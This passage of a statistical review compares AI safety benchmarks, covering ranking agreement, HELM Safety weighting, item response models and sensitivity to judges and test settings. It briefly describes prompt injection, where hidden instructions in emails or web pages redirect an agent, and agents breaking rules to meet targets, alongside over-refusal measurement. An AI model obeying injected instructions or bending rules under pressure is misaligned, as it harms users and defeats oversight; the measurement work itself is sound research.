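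Fonseca Rivera and colleagues keep contextual harm separate because AdvBench and Health-ORSC do not show the trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard that HarmBench does. But a string match that miscounts refusals could also hide such a trade-off. The team has released the replies and scores, so other researchers could rescore the AdvBench replies with HarmBench's judge and see whether AdvBench changes groups.

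### AIR-Bench 2024 and HarmBench

AIR-Bench 2024 was not among the eight benchmarks, and there appears to be no published correlation between it and HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. Zeng and colleagues compared the subjects that AIR-Bench and HarmBench cover, but not their rankings of models. Stanford's leaderboards allow a rough comparison of those rankings for six models. The AIR-Bench scores below are from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), and the HarmBench scores are from the Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). Both use version 1.16.0. The bottom row is calculated from the rounded scores and is not a published result.

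| Model | HarmBench | AIR-Bench average | System and operational risks | Content safety risks | Societal risks | Legal and rights-related risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
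| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Tau-b with HarmBench | | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The AIR-Bench average and HarmBench rank 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order. They disagree only about Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are 0.01 apart on HarmBench. They also agree closely for each of AIR-Bench's four main areas of risk. This is somewhat surprising, since HarmBench covers only 12 of AIR-Bench's 45 broader categories. A model's rank may depend more on its general readiness to refuse than on the subject of the request.

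Six models are too few to establish this, however, and these six are unusually easy to rank. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are far ahead of Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well ahead of DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4. Any benchmark that ranks these three groups in this order agrees with HarmBench on at least 12 of the 15 pairs of models, so its tau will be at least 0.60 even if it reverses the order within every group.

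Other comparisons give less reason to expect close agreement. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that rankings of 26 small models varied substantially across AIR-Bench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. Updating AIR-Bench's prompts can also affect models unequally. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tests 14 models on the 2024 prompts and on modernised ones, all in English and scored by the same judge. The average score is 0.06 lower on the new prompts, but DeepSeek V3.2 loses 0.20 and Kimi K2 loses 0.19, while Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 improve slightly. Changing the prompts could therefore erase a lead of nearly 0.2 that one model has over another.

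### Agent benchmarks

Agreement is much lower among safety benchmarks for agents, systems that let a language model use tools such as email or a web browser. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four of these benchmarks. AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. ODCV-Bench checks whether an agent under pressure to meet a performance target breaks legal or ethical rules to meet it.

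Across the 11 models that completed all four tests, Kendall's W for the rankings is 0.10 (p = 0.94). Random rankings on four tests would average 0.25, so there is no sign of agreement. The table shows some of the reversals, and higher scores in it mean a model is less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
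| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 has the worst score on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the best score on ODCV-Bench and ties for the worst on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick is by far the most vulnerable on InjecAgent but has the second-best score on ODCV-Bench.

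The exact value of W is uncertain. Recalculating it from the rounded scores gives 0.19 with a correction for ties and 0.15 without one, both also below 0.25. Ten of the 11 models tie at 0.00 on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranks them. Without InjecAgent, W for the other three benchmarks is still 0.19, compared with an average of 0.33 for random rankings.

Small samples explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. AgentHarm used only 50 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of 0.06 runs from 0.02 to 0.16, a range that includes most of the tested models' scores. AgentDojo is more reliable. It simulates several workplaces, including a bank and a travel service, and the rankings from four of them agree closely, with a tau-b of 0.76 to 0.92 between them. Yet AgentDojo's strongest correlation with another benchmark is negative (a tau-b of −0.53 with ODCV-Bench),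 and it is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Wang and colleagues also found little agreement among agent-safety benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.22. A statistical check on how many factors to keep supported none in their panel of 18 models, whereas the same kind of check supported three among 134 models. They consider their panel too small to settle the question.

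These tests can disagree without any of them being faulty, because refusing a harmful task, ignoring a hidden instruction and following rules under pressure are different behaviours, and a developer may train a model well in one and neglect another. For example, a model can refuse an openly harmful request from its user and still obey a harmful instruction hidden in an email. Kaiyom and colleagues chose the five parts of HELM Safety because each emphasises a distinct risk, and four of the parts would add nothing to the ranking if all five ranked models identically.

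### Tests that claim the same target

Disagreement is harder to explain when two tests are designed to measure the same behaviour. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test vulnerability to prompt injection, but attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded essentially every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. A company that used only one of them would judge these models defenceless or secure depending on which it chose.

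Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to real vulnerability. They argue that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and that the rankings are consistent across workplaces. That consistency rules out a problem in a single workplace, but not a scoring error common to all of them. The InjecAgent result is unlikely to reflect an easy test, because the team used the benchmark's stronger attack setting after the basic one produced success rates near zero for most models.

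Agreement also varies among over-refusal tests. *SSP-Bench* compares three existing tests with its own generated questions, which are harmless but close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. OR-Bench has a tau of 0.60 with the generated set, while XSTest has a tau of −0.16. With 20 models, −0.16 is only about one standard error from zero, so it is better read as no relationship than as a reversed ranking. *SSP-Bench* suggests that XSTest measures a different aspect of over-refusal.

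*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) offers a possible reason. It compares five models on OR-Bench and XSTest. Several refuse harmless requests much more often on XSTest, where questions use alarming words in innocent ways. The choice of judge is unlikely to be the cause, since over-refusal results from two judges made by different developers correlated at 0.99. Models that react strongly to single words may do badly on XSTest and still do well on OR-Bench.

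## What decides a model's place in the HELM Safety average?

HELM Safety weights its five sets of prompts equally, but HarmBench affects the ranking far more than the other four. Among the six models the Future of Life Institute compared, HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while scores on each of the other sets vary by at most 0.08. A set on which all models score about the same adds about the same amount to every average, so it hardly affects the order.

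GPT-5 has the highest average of the six and Grok-4 the lowest. Added up over the five sets, GPT-5's lead is 0.72 points. HarmBench supplies 0.58 of that, or 81%. SimpleSafetyTests supplies 0.08, BBQ and Anthropic Red Team supply 0.03 each, and XSTest supplies nothing. (These figures and the other calculations for the six models are arithmetic on the Institute's rounded scores.)

### Equal weights, unequal influence

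The same thing happens in university league tables and other composite indicators. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, and counts each for a third. If the three scores are uncorrelated and the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others, the squared correlation with the overall rating is 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the other two. The ranking then depends mostly on publications, even though the dean meant to value all three equally.

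One measure of this influence is the effective weight, which comes from research on psychological and educational tests. For a set with official weight w and scores x, in an average y,

effective weight = covariance(wx, y) / variance(y)

The sets' effective weights add up to 1, so each weight is that set's share of the variation in the average. For the six models, the weights are as follows.

| Set | Lowest score | Highest score | Official weight | Effective weight |
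|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 | 0.98 | 20% | 82% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 | 1.00 | 20% | 9% |
| BBQ | 0.93 | 0.99 | 20% | 5% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.96 | 1.00 | 20% | 4% |
| XSTest | 0.95 | 0.99 | 20% | under 1% |

The six models rank in the same order on the published averages as on HarmBench, except that Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro tie at an average of 0.91. Those two are only 0.01 apart on HarmBench, so the other four sets can affect how they compare. In general, HarmBench separates models that differ a lot in how readily they refuse, and the other four sets determine the order of models with nearly equal HarmBench scores.

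HELM's leaderboard for general ability shows a similar pattern. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) also ranks models by their mean score on five sets. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first, mainly because of a high score on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. Other models had the best scores on the sets for knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and dialogue.

### Saturation

HarmBench has the most influence on a model's place in the average because the other sets have become too easy for most of the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top five models perform statistically alike and are close to the highest score that seems achievable. If they perform alike but are still well below that ceiling, it calls the benchmark "stagnated".

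Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using the 81 models with complete results. They wanted to know whether any of its sets measures harmful refusal, their term for a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. BBQ does not test this, so they examined the other four sets and used only the harmful prompts from XSTest. Mean pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94 on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, but 0.67 on HarmBench.

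When scores are this high, chance alone can produce an entire ranking. If two models each fail 3% of requests like those in SimpleSafetyTests, and every reply is an independent draw, their scores on the 100 prompts will differ about five times out of six, although neither model is safer. Ten such models would typically be spread over about five percentage points. Chance also affects HarmBench scores, but their standard error is only about 0.02, and many models differ by 0.1 or more.

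Stanford AIMS Lab marks HarmBench as saturated along with the other three sets, which seems to contradict the audit, but the two may be using different standards. GPT-5 scores 0.98 on HarmBench, which leaves little room to separate the best models, but the set still separates models across the full group of 81. A saturated set can also remain useful for testing weak models.

HELM is unlikely to replace the easy sets. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. Kaiyom and colleagues warned in 2024 that the top models' high scores indicated potential saturation and that the field needed harder benchmarks.

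The dean in the earlier example could give the three scores equal influence by standardising them, that is, dividing each by its standard deviation. Doing this for HELM Safety would make the average worse, because among the six models a lead of 0.03 on XSTest would count as much as a lead of 0.53 on HarmBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro is currently 0.06 behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the average. It would almost catch up because of small leads on XSTest and Anthropic Red Team that may be largely luck. The plain mean at least gives little influence to benchmarks that barely distinguish the models.

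### Does HarmBench measure one attribute?

If HarmBench largely decides the average, the average is only as easy to interpret as HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues reasoned that if a single tendency to refuse explains all the replies, one number per language model should be enough to predict which requests it will refuse. They tested this on data from 81 language models and 398 items.

First they turned HELM's scores into passes and failures. Two judges grade each reply on a five-point scale, and a reply passed only if both gave it the top grade. They then hid a fifth of the table at random, fitted statistical models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden results. They repeated this with five different random splits. The measure of error was log-loss:

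log-loss = −(1/n) Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the statistical model gave to the result that occurred, and n is the number of hidden results. Perfect predictions give 0, and assigning every result a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

The statistical models are versions of item response theory. The simplest lets items differ only in difficulty. Others add discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates safer language models from less safe ones. The most flexible also adds a floor, the chance that even the least safe language model passes an item. The multidimensional versions give each language model several abilities. The three-ability version has one each for HarmBench's standard, contextual and copyright requests.

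| Abilities per language model | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|
| One, with items differing only in difficulty | 0.330 |
| One, with discrimination and a floor added | 0.322 |
| Two to ten, with no labels given in advance | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three, by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven, by subject | 0.255 |

The three-ability version beat the best one-ability version in all five splits. The drop from 0.322 to 0.258 means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct result rose from about 72% to 77%. Stewart and colleagues prefer three abilities to seven because the predictions are nearly as good and the statistical model is simpler. They claim that one ability is too few, but not that three is the true number.

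Stewart and colleagues' one-ability version with difficulty and discrimination but no floor had a log-loss of 0.470, far worse than the version with difficulty alone. The more flexible version can reproduce the simpler one by giving every item the same discrimination, so it should fit the training data at least as well. Its poor fit suggests that the software did not find the best solution. The main conclusion doesn't depend on that figure, because moving from one ability to three still reduced the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263 when items differed only in difficulty.

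A single ability score per model still predicts a lot. Predicting the overall pass rate of 0.67 for every reply gives a log-loss of about 0.63. The best one-ability version achieves roughly five-sixths of the reduction from 0.63 to 0.258, although some of this comes from accounting for item difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a one-ability version to the same leaderboard data. When it was tested on pairs of one passed and one failed result from outside the training data, it gave the passed result the higher probability of passing 92% of the time.

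These results fit the earlier finding that 17 random HarmBench requests rank models in almost the same order as all 400 do. A random sample contains roughly the same mix of request types as the full set, so it measures the same mix of abilities. The high correlation between the two rankings shows that HarmBench is consistent, but it would be just as high whether HarmBench measured one ability or several.

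### Copyright requests

Of the three abilities, standard and contextual refusal are the most closely correlated, at 0.785, so a language model that refuses short harmful requests usually also refuses ones with a supporting passage. Copyright correlates with these two at only 0.451 and 0.603. When Stewart and colleagues divided the items by subject instead, most subjects other than copyright correlated with each other at about 0.65 to 0.85, while copyright correlated with them at 0.34 to 0.64.

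A language model can fail a copyright request in the intended way only if it has memorised the protected passage and is willing to supply it. Writing a harassing message doesn't require memorising any particular text. Stewart and colleagues think this is probably why copyright separates from the other types, but they did not measure memorisation.

The judges could also weaken the link between copyright scores and refusal. HELM uses general language models in place of the original fingerprint matching, and they might pass a faithful copy because it looks harmless, or fail an invented passage because the tested model appeared to comply.

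The 100 copyright items make up a quarter of the HarmBench score and a twentieth of the HELM Safety average. Passing all of them rather than none would therefore raise a model's average by 0.05. DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4 are only 0.03 apart, so differences in memorised text could in principle change how models rank.

Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items to test whether they alone caused the poor fit of a single ability. They then compared one ability with two, one for standard and one for contextual requests. Two abilities again predicted better in all five splits, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, about a quarter of the earlier gain. The two comparisons use somewhat different statistical models, so the fraction is rough, but copyright seems to account for much of the problem. The remaining 298 items come fairly close to measuring one thing. Stewart and colleagues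 say the gain supports some additional structure but does not establish two distinct attributes. Anyone who wants a refusal score from HELM could reasonably drop the copyright items and report them separately.

Both comparisons use HELM's judges and a strict pass mark, so a reply that one judge graded slightly below perfect counts the same as full compliance. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from how the judges grade borderline replies. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original judge, and they limit their conclusions to HELM's version of the benchmark.

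### Do developers' models fail different items?

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when language models from two groups have the same estimated ability but pass an item at different rates. A difference in average safety between the groups is therefore not enough to show DIF. In this panel, 48 closed models had an average HarmBench pass rate of 0.776 and 33 open-weight models averaged 0.507, but no item showed significant DIF between the two groups.

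The main comparison was between OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11. Their average pass rates were similar, at 0.866 and 0.889. The team sorted models into three bands by ability and then calculated, for each item, an odds ratio over the bands:

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

In each band, A is the number of OpenAI models that pass the item and B the number that fail it. C and D are the same counts for Anthropic, and N is the total. If α is 1, equally able models from the two developers have the same odds of passing. Suppose 6 of 8 OpenAI models and 1 of 4 Anthropic models pass in one band. The odds are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 3 for Anthropic, so that band alone gives an odds ratio of 9.

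With 398 items and so few models, some large ratios will occur by chance. The team simulated 5,000 tables in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged a real item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of those simulated ratios. This standard allows a 5% chance of one or more false alarms across all the items.

Thirteen items met the criterion when the team matched models on the single HarmBench score, but only one did when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability. A second method, which treats ability as continuous instead of dividing it into bands, flagged 17 items on the single score and two when applied to each type separately.

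Combining different abilities into one score can by itself create differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose two models each pass 350 items, but one fails mostly copyright requests and the other mostly contextual ones. Their total scores are equal, so the first model will do worse on a typical copyright item than expected from its score. If one developer's models tend to fail copyright requests and the other's tend to fail contextual ones, many items will appear to favour one developer. Matching models on copyright ability removes the discrepancy.

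However, the drop from 13 items to one doesn't show that developers' models differ only in this way. If Anthropic's models were better at refusing every contextual request, their estimated contextual ability would include that advantage, and no single contextual item would stand out. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Some differences also remained when they divided the items by subject. The first method flagged two cybercrime items, and the second flagged four.

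A looser test, which judges each item separately at the 5% level, gives further reason for doubt. About 20 of the 398 items should be flagged by chance. The first method flagged 94 on the single score and 50 after matching within types, which is still more than twice the number expected.

The groups also contain fewer independent models than entries. Anthropic's 11 entries include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking, and OpenAI's include three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so behavior common to one model family can be mistaken for independent evidence from several models. Stewart and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the differences on the single score.

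### One average or a comparison on every set?

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who rank countries, describes the dispute over combining indicators into a single score. Supporters argue that a single score captures something real and draws attention from the media and policymakers. Opponents would publish only the separate indicators, because they consider the choice of weights arbitrary. The Handbook says that composite scores are easier to interpret than many separate figures and promote accountability, but warns that they can hide serious failings.

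A mean also has technical advantages over the mean win rate, which HELM's earlier leaderboards used. The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the sets. Xu and colleagues replaced it because it depends on which models are in the comparison and because tiny score differences can reverse ranks. For example, if Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.98 instead of 0.96 on XSTest, it would have overtaken GPT-5 for first place by win rate across the six safety scores, counting ties as half a win. Its average would have risen by only 0.004, leaving it in second place.

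The mean of the scores, the sum of standardised scores and the mean win rate all rank these six models in the same order: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4. A buyer who only wants to avoid the weakest models on these tests could use any of the three methods.

The main objection to a mean is that a good result on one test set can cancel a bad result on another. A model that gains 0.05 on BBQ, the social bias test, can comply with five more of the 100 severe requests in SimpleSafetyTests and keep the same average. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that averaging assumes the scores are all of the same kind, and proposes voting rules that treat each set as a voter. But sets, unlike voters, don't need to be treated equally, as *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) notes, and a developer may choose to weight some more heavily.

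Combining sets that rank models differently is still difficult with voting. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports that Zhang and Hardt used Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems, to study multi-task benchmarks and found a trade-off between diversity and stability. HELM Safety's five sets were chosen for their diversity.

A stricter method, which economists call Pareto dominance, uses no weights. One model ranks as safer than another only if it scores at least as well on every set and better on at least one. On the four sets other than BBQ, this ranks 8 of the 15 pairs among the six models. For example, GPT-5 scores at least as well as Llama 4 Maverick on every set and better on three. With BBQ included, only 5 pairs can be ranked. GPT-5 no longer ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, because Claude scores 0.99 on BBQ and GPT-5 scores 0.97.

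The rule prevents a strong result from hiding a weak one, but it also lets a tiny difference on a saturated set block a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.92 on HarmBench and Grok-4 scores 0.40, yet Claude does not rank as safer under the rule because Grok-4 is ahead by 0.01 on XSTest. That gap is four or five prompts out of 450 and could easily be due to chance. Adding more saturated sets would leave fewer pairs of models ranked, even if the new sets added no information.

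Uncertainty estimates would help with this, but safety benchmarks rarely supply them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of replies in one of two categories, such as safe and unsafe, typically reported without confidence intervals. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, so on most benchmarks a minor lapse lowers the score as much as a dangerous one.

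A compromise is to ignore differences of 0.02 or less, which on XSTest is a little under two standard errors of the difference between two models. This margin is a judgement and should vary with the size of the set. One model then counts as safer than another if it is ahead by more than 0.02 on at least one set and never behind by more than 0.02. On the four sets other than BBQ, this rule settles 13 of the 15 pairs. In one of the remaining pairs, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro are within 0.02 of each other on all four sets, so there is no good reason from these scores to prefer either. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.27 on HarmBench but trails it by 0.03 on XSTest, and a buyer would have to decide which difference matters more.

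## How much do rankings depend on the judge and the test settings?

A judge that is equally strict with every model changes all the scores but not the ranking. If it is stricter with one model than with the rest, that model can move several places, even if the average score hardly changes. Test settings, such as the wording of a question or the randomness allowed in a reply, can affect scores and rankings in the same ways. The size of a change in scores therefore doesn't show whether a ranking is reliable.

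### Twelve wordings for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one reply from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 text requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same replies under twelve versions of its instructions. All twelve define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. They differ in whether they tell the judge to assess a reply claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they give it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations comes in three paraphrases.

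| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Places held (1 = safest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 3–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3–5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 6 |

Six wordings give the same order of models, three give that order with one tie, and three swap Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a neighbour in the ranking. The mean Kendall's tau between the rankings is 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96), so two wordings typically agree on about 14 of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3's rate nearly triples between the most lenient wording and the strictest, but the model ranks last every time. The ranks are based on the published rates and ignore three ties.

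Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times. In 83.6% of the resamples, at least two wordings gave different answers about whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer. This is less serious than it sounds, because a resample counts even if only one of the twelve wordings differs from the rest. Zhang describes MiniMax M2's first place as stable, but MiniMax and GPT-4.1 changed places under at least one wording in 51.5% of the resamples. The two score within about three points of each other when the judge works claim by claim.

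Which paraphrase was used mattered more than the persona or the claim-by-claim method. The judge labeled 16% to 18% of all replies harmful under the third paraphrase in each group, compared with 6% to 14% under the other two. One of these stricter paraphrases describes the judge as "a seasoned content safety specialist", while its milder counterpart uses "a senior AI safety evaluator".

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a much smaller effect of wording on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judges graded 141 replies under several wordings. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the average score, and the choice of judge for 43.8%. Another 12.4% came from combinations of wording and judge, which suggests that a phrase can make one judge stricter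 but not another. Such effects partly cancel across three judges, but Zhang's main experiment has only one, so they appear there as effects of wording.

Most of the variation in Zhang's scores comes from copyright requests. Their harmful rate changed by 39.6 percentage points between wordings, while no other category changed by more than 5.4. Copyright requests are a quarter of the set, so they account for about four-fifths of the 12-point range in the average rate over the six models (calculated from the published figures). The judge's definition of harm fits them poorly because a page copied from a novel isn't actionable information. The original benchmark's fingerprint matching avoids this problem.

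Using stored replies isolates the effect of the judge but leaves other sources of instability untested. Each model answered each request once, with randomness turned off, and a second set of replies might reorder models with similar rates. The experiment also can't show how a different system prompt or an attack would affect the ranking, because those change the replies. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so it is unclear which wording is the most accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded its own replies, and Zhang did not test whether it favours them. The figures for GLM-5 need extra care because the paper's main results give its rate a range of 18.6 points, while a robustness check gives 6.4.

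### Agreement on single replies

Studies of judges usually report how often two judges give the same reply the same label. If nearly all replies are safe, two judges will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise an unsafe one. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each flag 50 of 1,000 replies as unsafe, but only 10 replies are flagged by both. They agree on 92% of the replies, but chance would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is 0.16. If each judge had flagged half the replies, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

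In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues had four classifiers grade the same replies from five older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B. Across the six pairs of classifiers, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.001 to 0.384 on HarmBench's standard requests and from 0.002 to 0.185 on Do-Not-Answer.

Some of these values are unsurprising because two of the four classifiers look for toxic language, and a reply can explain how to commit a crime in polite words. The other two classifiers, from HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, come closer to measuring the same thing. They agree more than any other pair on both sets of requests, but their kappas are only 0.384 and 0.185. The second value is probably low in part because four of the five models refused at least 92% of the Do-Not-Answer requests, leaving few unsafe replies to agree on.

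In the eight-benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, Do-Not-Answer grouped with a test of truthfulness instead of with HarmBench. If the two benchmarks' classifiers disagree this much about the same replies, the classifiers may have contributed to the split.

Agreement also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge GPT-4o mini's replies to requests from AIR-Bench 2024. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two judges. For violence, crime and similar subjects, alpha on whether a reply was safe ranged from 0.42 to 0.61, depending on the language. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields, it was about zero, although the judges gave the same label 74% to 79%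 of the time.

Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Developers also disagree about whether models should give such advice, and if a benchmark covers it, the judge's instructions have to specify an answer. The experiment can't show whether rankings would change, because a single model wrote all the replies.

Judges can also disagree because their designers define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six grading methods with human labels on 400 replies to attacks. The JailbreakRadar method counts indirect or incomplete help as a success for the attacker, while StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing the help is. Five of the methods used the same language model, so differences among them come from their instructions and procedures. The sixth, HarmBench's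 classifier, matched the human label 88.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best method, JADES. JADES may have had a slight advantage because its creators also built the set of replies.

### Why a ranking can survive disagreement

A benchmark averages hundreds of labels for each model, so disagreements that fall evenly across models mostly cancel. Ignoring differences between items, the score that a judge gives a model has four parts:

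score = overall average + model effect + judge effect + model-by-judge effect

The judge effect is a judge's general strictness, which shifts every model's score by the same amount and so doesn't change the differences between models. Only the model-by-judge effect, which is how much harsher or more lenient a judge is toward a particular model, can change their order.

Suppose one judge flags 5%, 20% and 40% of the replies from three models. A stricter judge flags all of those and a tenth of the remaining replies, for totals of 14.5%, 28% and 46%. Both judges rank the models in the same order, although their agreement on the first model's replies, measured by kappa, is only 0.47.

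Several studies have measured both kinds of agreement. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded 15,822 replies to harmful requests in Bengali. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), two judges graded nine models on 22 cybersecurity tasks. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the twelve wordings among three judges.

| Source | What changed | Kappa on single replies | Correlation between rankings |
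|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, main experiment | Wording | 0.62 | tau 0.89 |
| Zhang, second experiment | Wording and judge | 0.47 | tau 0.74 |
| *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* | Judge | 0.79 | rho 0.98 |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | Judge | 0.99 | rho 0.98 |

The two lower rows have the same rank correlation but clearly different kappa values. Zhang's second experiment shows less agreement than the first, but its design doesn't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. GLM-5 appears to be the strictest of the three judges, with a harmful rate of 14.2%, but it also received all the third paraphrases, which are strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 17% with those paraphrases in the main experiment, so GLM-5 may be more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

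The pattern also holds for images and for broader social harms. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) tests 12 models on Korean prompts that combine text and images. On one of its two sets of prompts, the average attack success rate was 33.1% with one judge and 24.0% with another, but the same models came first and last under all four rules for using or combining the two judges. No model moved more than two places when the team excluded the judge from that model's own family. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms, found only moderate agreement between judges on single prompts but stable rankings of 11 models.

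Rankings are less reliable when judges disagree mainly about particular models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, reports that the attack success rates from two recent judges differ by roughly 30 percentage points for both DeepSeek 7B and Qwen3 8B. A model that ranks 20 points behind Qwen3 8B under one judge could therefore rank ahead of it under the other. Such disagreement may be more common for weak models, whose replies can be hard to classify as help or refusal.

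Judges that give very similar scores can still rank nearly tied models differently. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety test for AI systems that act in physical settings, three models scored within 1.9 points of one another. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge changed their order, although no score moved by more than 1.5 points.

### Changing the test settings

Test settings can affect both what a model writes and how its answer is scored. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B. It varied the prompt template, the randomness of the replies, the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five) and the scoring rule. One scoring rule took the answer from the text the model wrote, while the other took the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

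Four of the five benchmarks had 48 combinations of settings, and CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, had 12. The flip rate for a pair of models is the share of combinations in which the model that usually ranks lower comes out ahead, so it can't exceed 50%. The table shows the pair with the highest flip rate on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest flip rate | Orders seen, out of 6 possible |
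|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Over-refusal | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | 3 |

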